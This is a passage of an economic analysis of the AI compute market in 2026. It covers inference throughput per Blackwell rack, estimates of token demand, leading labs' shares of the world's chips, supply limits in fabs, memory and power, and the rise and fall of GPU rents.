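The two are equal at B = 869, when the rack generates 869,000 tokens in about 1.3 seconds. A larger batch doesn't increase throughput, because arithmetic is then the limit.

Real racks are slower than this. Using 111 test runs, Epoch AI estimated that chips reach 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their rated memory speed. The model also includes speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them in one pass. The result is about 400,000 tokens per second for each GB200 rack. Multiplied across all the racks, that gives these totals:

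| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Typical use | Output tokens per second, all Blackwell chips |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | General questions | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | Average coding request | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | Long agent session | 500 million |

The last row probably understates supply. The calculation treats every request as a single turn, so it assumes the rack processes all 128,000 tokens from scratch. The coding agents in *TraceLab* read nearly all of their history from the cache, which takes much less arithmetic.

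### How Epoch AI measured demand

No one measures how many tokens customers would buy at current prices if there were enough chips, so Epoch AI uses substitutes such as the number of tokens processed. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, and the newsletter Exponential View estimated about 5 billion for all providers. Both totals include input and output tokens, and both had grown around tenfold in a year.

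The other way to estimate demand is to extrapolate from the heaviest users. There were about 30 million software engineers in 2025, and 47 percent of developers in one survey used AI every day, which implies about 14 million daily users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or roughly a million output tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, which would buy 25 million output tokens of Kimi K2.6. If all 14 million engineers used as many tokens as Meta's staff, they would need about 200 million output tokens a second. At Apple's limit, they would need about 4 billion.

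The high figure is implausible as a forecast of sales. Fourteen million people spending $300 a day would spend about $1.5 trillion a year, and $300 is the most Apple allows its engineers to use, not what they typically use. The low figure implies about $12 a day per person, or about $60 billion a year, which is less than Anthropic's run-rate revenue in October 2026.

### When demand would overtake supply

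Epoch AI gives no date and says only that a crunch is near, "if not already here". Its figures are enough to calculate one. If supply S grows 3.4-fold a year and demand D grows g-fold, demand catches up after

t = ln(S/D) / ln(g/3.4) years.

The table starts at the end of 2025 with S = 6 billion, the figure for average coding requests.

| Yearly growth in demand | If demand starts at 0.2 billion | If demand starts at 4 billion |
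|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | Early 2029 | Spring 2026 |
| Fivefold | 2034 | Early 2027 |
| 3.4-fold | Never | Never |

If demand grows tenfold, a twentyfold difference in starting demand moves the date by less than three years. The growth rate matters much more, but its estimate is the weaker of the two.

The tenfold growth is in tokens that providers served, so it can't have outrun the supply of chips. If capacity with a fixed model grew 3.4-fold over the same period, either each unit of capacity produced about three times as many tokens or providers filled chips that had been idle. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms bring about a threefold gain each year, which would account for the whole difference. Measured in compute, use may then have grown about as fast as supply. The match is partly coincidence, because token counts also include cached tokens and tokens from small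 models, which take less compute. Epoch AI acknowledges that it leaves out efficiency gains, and that these gains both displace large models and create new uses for them.

These totals don't include demand that providers turn away. That demand shows up in usage caps, closed subscriptions and high rents, so the cases of Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot are better evidence of a shortage than the growth in tokens.

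The supply figure also looks far too large for a year in which labs were turning customers away. All providers together processed 5 billion tokens a second. At 25 tokens read for each one written, about 0.19 billion of those would be output tokens, and the Blackwell chips could produce 6 billion, roughly thirty times as many. Three corrections narrow the gap. About half of OpenAI's compute went to research in 2025. Epoch AI's guesses about profit margins imply that GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much to serve as Kimi K2.6. A fleet sized for the busiest hour might be 31 percent idle on average, as in Zhu's marketplace example. Together these reduce the 6 billion to about 0.55 billion, still nearly three times the output tokens served. Counting the other 60 percent of the world's computing power would raise the supply further.

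Epoch AI's post predicted that the price of tokens from large models would rise and everyday users would move to smaller ones. Its record so far is mixed. The price of OpenAI's top model rose from about $30 per million output tokens in April to $50 in September, but Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20 percent in the same month.

### Who uses the world's AI chips

A lab can run short of computing power while the world has spare chips, because others own or use most chips. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips by the end of 2025. Installing them takes time, so Epoch AI estimated in May that about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. In September, Epoch AI published estimates for the five labs with the most compute.

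| Lab | H100e in use, end of 2025 | 90 percent interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |
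| Total | 6.13 million | | 38% |

In May, Epoch AI wrote that the five probably had less than half of the world's compute. The September figures are consistent with that if installation takes one quarter. If it takes two, the total comes to 51 percent of 12 million, although a longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta.

The OpenAI figure is the most reliable. It is based on the company's own statement of its electrical power, and a separate calculation from its cloud bill gives 1.64 million H100e (Epoch AI). Anthropic's is based on a rival's estimate of 1.4 gigawatts, but two Amazon campuses alone probably supplied it with 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, so a total above a million is plausible. For DeepMind and Meta, the size of the parent company's fleet is fairly well known, but the shares assigned to the AI labs, about 46 percent for DeepMind and 52 percent for Meta, are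 largely guesswork.

The world's remaining chips run recommendation systems for advertising and social media, smaller developers' models, open-weight models, and work in areas such as biology and robotics. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle own about two thirds of all AI compute, up from around 60 percent at the start of 2024 (Epoch AI).

### How long the labs can outgrow the industry

Because the leading labs use a minority of the chips, they can grow faster than chip production by taking capacity from others, as Anthropic did when it rented Colossus 1. Suppose the top two labs have a 20 percent share and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. After t years their share is

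0.20 × (4/3)^t.

If the two labs' share of the world's compute grows by a factor of 4/3 each year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(4/3) = 2.4 years. From 20 percent at the end of 2025, it would reach 40 percent by the middle of 2028 and 84 percent by the end of 2030. It can't keep rising for much longer after that, because it would be close to 100 percent in 2031.

Epoch AI's September data suggest that the labs' room to increase their share of the world's computing power is shrinking faster. OpenAI and Anthropic together went from about 0.6 million H100e at the end of 2024 to 2.93 million a year later, a 4.9-fold rise. If they kept growing at that rate while the world's stock tripled each year, their 18 percent share would double in 1.4 years and reach 100 percent in mid-2029. The growth rate could be quite different, because Anthropic's 2024 fleet is a rough estimate from spending, with an interval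 of 145,000 to 298,000 H100e. The labs will also find it harder to take over other companies' chips as their share grows, since long-term contracts cover much of the remaining supply.

Once the labs can no longer take a larger share of the world's AI chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as the total supply. Epoch AI expects total spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. AI chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so fourfold annual growth in computing power would require spending to roughly triple each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would have to reach about $3 trillion in 2028 and $9.5 trillion in 2029, around 8 percent of world output. Epoch AI concludes that fourfold growth can continue only if AI itself speeds up the economy dramatically. If spending stayed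 flat, new chips would still add to the stock each year, so computing power would keep growing, but more slowly.

### Chips, memory, power and places to build

The cloud companies are spending far more than the companies that supply them. The Economist, in the article carried by Hindustan Times, compared the five largest cloud companies with about 50 makers of chips, chipmaking tools, servers and cooling equipment. Between 2024 and 2026 the cloud companies tripled their combined investment to more than $750 billion. Over the same period the suppliers' investment grew by about 50 percent, and for every $3 that the cloud companies spend, the suppliers will spend less than $1.

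TSMC's most advanced factories were running at full capacity in the spring of 2026. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that a new one takes two to three years to build, so a factory begun that spring would open in 2028 or 2029. TSMC planned to invest about $55 billion in 2026, 34 percent more than the year before, but its investment has fallen as a share of sales, from about half in 2022 to a third. The falling share is stronger evidence of what TSMC expects than Wei's description of supply as "very tight", because the company would lose sales if it invested too little. Elon Musk plans a giant chip factory, but it is unlikely to produce anything before 2028.

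AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make in large quantities. All three said they had sold most of their 2026 supply, and The Economist reported that demand is expected to exceed supply at least into 2029. Ordinary processors have become scarce too, because agents use them to coordinate their work. Morgan Stanley estimates that an agent system needs one such processor for each AI chip, compared with one for every 12 in a chatbot.

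Power and sites limit how many data centres can be built. J.J. Kardwell, who runs the cloud company Vultr, told The Wall Street Journal that customers had already taken all the power available through 2026 (The Decoder). Local opposition and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion of American data-centre projects in 2025, according to a count that The Economist cites. In April 2026 Maine's legislature voted to ban new data centres above 20 megawatts until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill. More than ten other states were considering similar measures. After Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, udn's *周末鬼故事多一則？* (2026) described more proposals from Democrats to restrict or pause construction, and suggested that such laws could allow Anthropic and OpenAI to shrink some of their commitments.

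| Limit | Who expects it to bind | When |
|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Ivan Chiam of SemiAnalysis, a research firm | Spring 2026, when there were too few to fill the data centres being built |
| Advanced chip factories | TSMC | Until new factories open, two to three years after work starts |
| High-bandwidth memory | The Economist | At least until 2029 |
| Electric power | Vultr's chief executive | Through 2026 |
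| Spending on chips and data centres | Epoch AI | Once the leading labs run out of other companies' capacity, perhaps 2028 to 2031 |

Chiam's statement implies that in the spring, buildings were waiting for chips. As chip output rises, chips could instead end up waiting for buildings with power, because new power lines and generating plants also take years. S&P Global Energy reports an estimate by its sister firm 451 Research that the world will need more than 60 gigawatts of additional data-centre capacity by the end of 2030 just to house the expected servers. OpenAI wants to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, and SpaceX says it will add about 10 in 2027 alone, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁* (2026). On that estimate, these two companies would account for well over half of the world's new capacity, so either the estimate is too low or some of these plans will not be carried out.

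### What rents show about scarcity

Chip rents are a test of scarcity that doesn't rely on what labs say. Chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age and faster ones replace them. If the rent on an old chip rises, customers who can't get new chips are probably bidding for it.

In early 2026 rents rose for both new and old chips. The hourly rent for a Blackwell chip rose from $2.75 to $4.08 in two months, according to an index from the data company Ornn. Renting an H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, cost about 30 percent more in April than in November 2025. The cloud company CoreWeave raised its prices by over 20 percent and began requiring smaller customers to sign three-year contracts instead of one-year ones.

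Rents kept climbing until the autumn. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, calculated from Ornn's data that by late October rents had risen since January by 35 percent for the H100, 120 percent for the B200, a Blackwell chip, and 160 percent for the H200 (Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*). Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year.

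In November rents began to fall. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported "a sudden overhang of supply". NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, which summarises the report, says one executive at an inference company saw multi-year rents on some advanced Nvidia chips drop 30 to 40 percent in a few weeks. Eugene Cheah, who runs Featherless AI, had just agreed to three-to-five-year Blackwell leases at up to 20 percent below October's average. Both run companies that rent chips, so they benefit from talk of falling rents. At a trading event for chip contracts, 59 percent of participants wanted to sell and 23 percent wanted to buy.

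SpaceX also cut its asking price for Blackwell chips in small clusters on short terms from $15–$15.50 an hour to $10–$12, according to a SemiAnalysis note reported in Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* (2026).

| Chip | Dollars per hour | When | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 2.75, rising to 4.08 | Two months to mid-April | Ornn's index of spot prices |
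| H100 | 2.74 | Mid-October | Transactions at smaller cloud companies |
| H100 | 3.53 | Mid-October | Median advertised price |
| H200 | 6.53 | Late November | Ornn's transaction price |
| B200 | 9.52 | Late November | "Implied" rental price |
| B300 | 10.85 | Late November | "Implied" rental price |

The rows measure different things, so the change from one to another is not a reliable measure of growth. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives the two H100 prices, which differ by 29 percent in the same week. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives the B200 and B300 prices.

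The fall in price is modest when measured by a single source. Ornn's hourly price for the B200 dropped 8.8 percent between 8 and 24 November. It had risen 120 percent by October, so the drop would leave it at about twice its January level. In early December TechCrunch reported that three price indices were fairly stable, which suggests that some companies had too many chips while others still wanted more. But udn notes that the indices mostly cover smaller cloud companies, not the giants that account for most of the demand.

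SpaceX's spending plans allow a rough estimate of how far rents could fall before owners lost money. The company plans to spend $390 billion on about 10 gigawatts in 2027, or $39 billion a gigawatt. A GB200 uses about 2.1 kilowatts including its share of the other equipment, so a gigawatt runs about 480,000 of them at a cost of $82,000 each. Paying that off over five years at 8 percent interest costs about $2.30 an hour, or $2.50 with electricity. If the chip is rented out 70 percent of the time, the owner needs to charge about $3.60. The $2.75 of early 2026 was therefore close to cost, and $9.52 is several times cost. SpaceX will buy newer chips than the GB200, so the cost per chip could differ.

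### A worsening shortage, a temporary one, or too many chips

Several people expect the shortage to last for years. Bank of America's analysts forecast in the spring that demand would exceed supply until at least 2029. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says that the world's computing infrastructure remains severely underbuilt, and Musk says that customers have asked for several times the capacity SpaceX could rent out. All three companies could benefit from this view, since OpenAI is raising money to build, SpaceX sells capacity, and banks earn fees when the industry borrows. The strongest evidence for a long shortage is that suppliers have been slow to invest, which they did not do to impress investors.

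In the middle view, the shortage ends as the capacity labs ordered in 2026 arrives. New Street Research, an equity research firm, says SpaceX's price cut brought small customers close to what Anthropic and Google already paid under their contracts, and doesn't regard it as a collapse (CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026)). The firm expects SpaceX to nearly double its spending on AI processors in 2027 and to earn gross margins of 40 to 50 percent in the long run. By the calculation above, such margins would put Blackwell rents at roughly $4 to $6 an hour, so rents could fall by half even if no one had built too much.

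Parekh (2026), in the technology newsletter *AI*, expects new US restrictions on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to free chips for American labs in the short term, just as other capacity becomes available to rent. This would ease the shortage without new factories.

Others think the industry has built too much. Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against US housing before 2008, says that if reports of a large fall in server rents are right, prices may fall further. Brokers say some start-ups are trying to rent out servers they committed to but don't need, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*. One of these start-ups was earning tens of millions of dollars a month from its main AI business. But brokers earn commissions on such deals, and another broker had always expected AI companies to rent out clusters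 between training runs.

Waters (2026), in *The Pump Before the Dump*, a personal blog, argues that the debts of smaller cloud companies are the real problem. Waters reports that Nvidia cut its commitments to them from $36 billion to $32 billion and made those commitments conditional on the companies finding finance. The debt of Nscale, one of Anthropic's suppliers, rose from $137.4 million in June to $5.5 billion in September, and the company says it needs more cash. The blog is a weak source, though these figures should be easy to check in company filings. If Nscale can't raise the money, Anthropic doesn't get the chips, so the figures at least partly support a different conclusion from Waters's, that financial trouble among cloud companies would make the labs' shortage worse.

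Demand has weakened in some places and not in others. According to udn's summary of a TechCrunch article, data from OpenRouter and the payments company Ramp show that overall spending on AI has stalled, partly because use did not rise enough to make up for cheaper tokens. Inside the labs, though, use is growing extremely fast. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, had recently been doubling about every month. That pace can't last, since it would mean a 4,000-fold rise in a year, but it shows that spare chips might go to the labs' own researchers.

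However, OpenAI has to pay for those chips, and the Financial Times reported that the company cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion. A lab that can't raise money stops adding to demand for chips, even if its researchers could use more.

By early December the middle view fitted the evidence best. Rents were falling from a level far above cost, and start-ups were giving up chips while Anthropic was still buying capacity at short notice. But the evidence covers only a few weeks, and the situation could change quickly. Demand for GPT-6 Astra filled OpenAI's systems within days in September, and a similarly popular model in the new year could use up the spare chips as fast.

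### Observations that would separate the views

| What to watch | Worsening shortage | Shortage ends as orders arrive | Too many chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-year rents on Blackwell chips | Rise again | Settle somewhat above cost | Fall below about $2.50 an hour |
| Rents on large training clusters | Keep rising | Fall, but after small clusters | Fall together with small clusters |
| Limits on subscribers | Tighten after each release | Loosen while token prices hold | Disappear, and labs cut prices to find use for chips |
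| Unsold servers | Sit in warehouses for lack of power | Sell within months | Stay unsold where power is available |

Multi-year rents are a better guide than hourly ones because most capacity is rented under long private contracts, and hourly prices cover a small, volatile part of the market. Cluster size also matters because a training run needs thousands of chips working together. Musk says that rents for large clusters are rising, sometimes considerably, while rents for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 chips are falling (IT之家). If he is right, the November figures mostly describe chips that a frontier lab could not easily use for training. He has an interest in saying so, and no public index separates large clusters from small ones.

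It is harder to observe why servers go unsold than how many do. If data centres can't get grid connections, their owners stop buying servers, so sellers' stock rises while rents on working chips stay high. If customers have lost interest, stock rises and rents fall everywhere. Rents fell in November, which suggests that customers have lost interest, but the new US restrictions in Asia could produce the same pattern.

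Anthropic's leases from SpaceX will be an early test of demand. Anthropic reportedly won't renew a cluster of about 50,000 H200 chips, and SpaceX is offering it to others for early 2027 at around $5 per chip-hour, below Ornn's price of $6.53. At that price it would bring in $2.2 billion a year, about 6 percent of what Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX at full delivery, so the end of this lease would be weak evidence about Anthropic's total demand. IT之家 reports that Anthropic executives told analysts the SpaceX lease would not continue past the middle of 2027, but Musk says Anthropic wants much more capacity, perhaps 10 gigawatts.

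Anthropic can give up most of this capacity at short notice from early 2027. If it replaces the chips with cheaper ones from Google, Amazon or Broadcom, its demand has not fallen and supply has caught up. If it gives them up without replacing them, it had more chips than it could use. If it keeps paying full price while cheaper capacity is on offer elsewhere, the chips it needs are probably still scarce, regardless of rents on small clusters.
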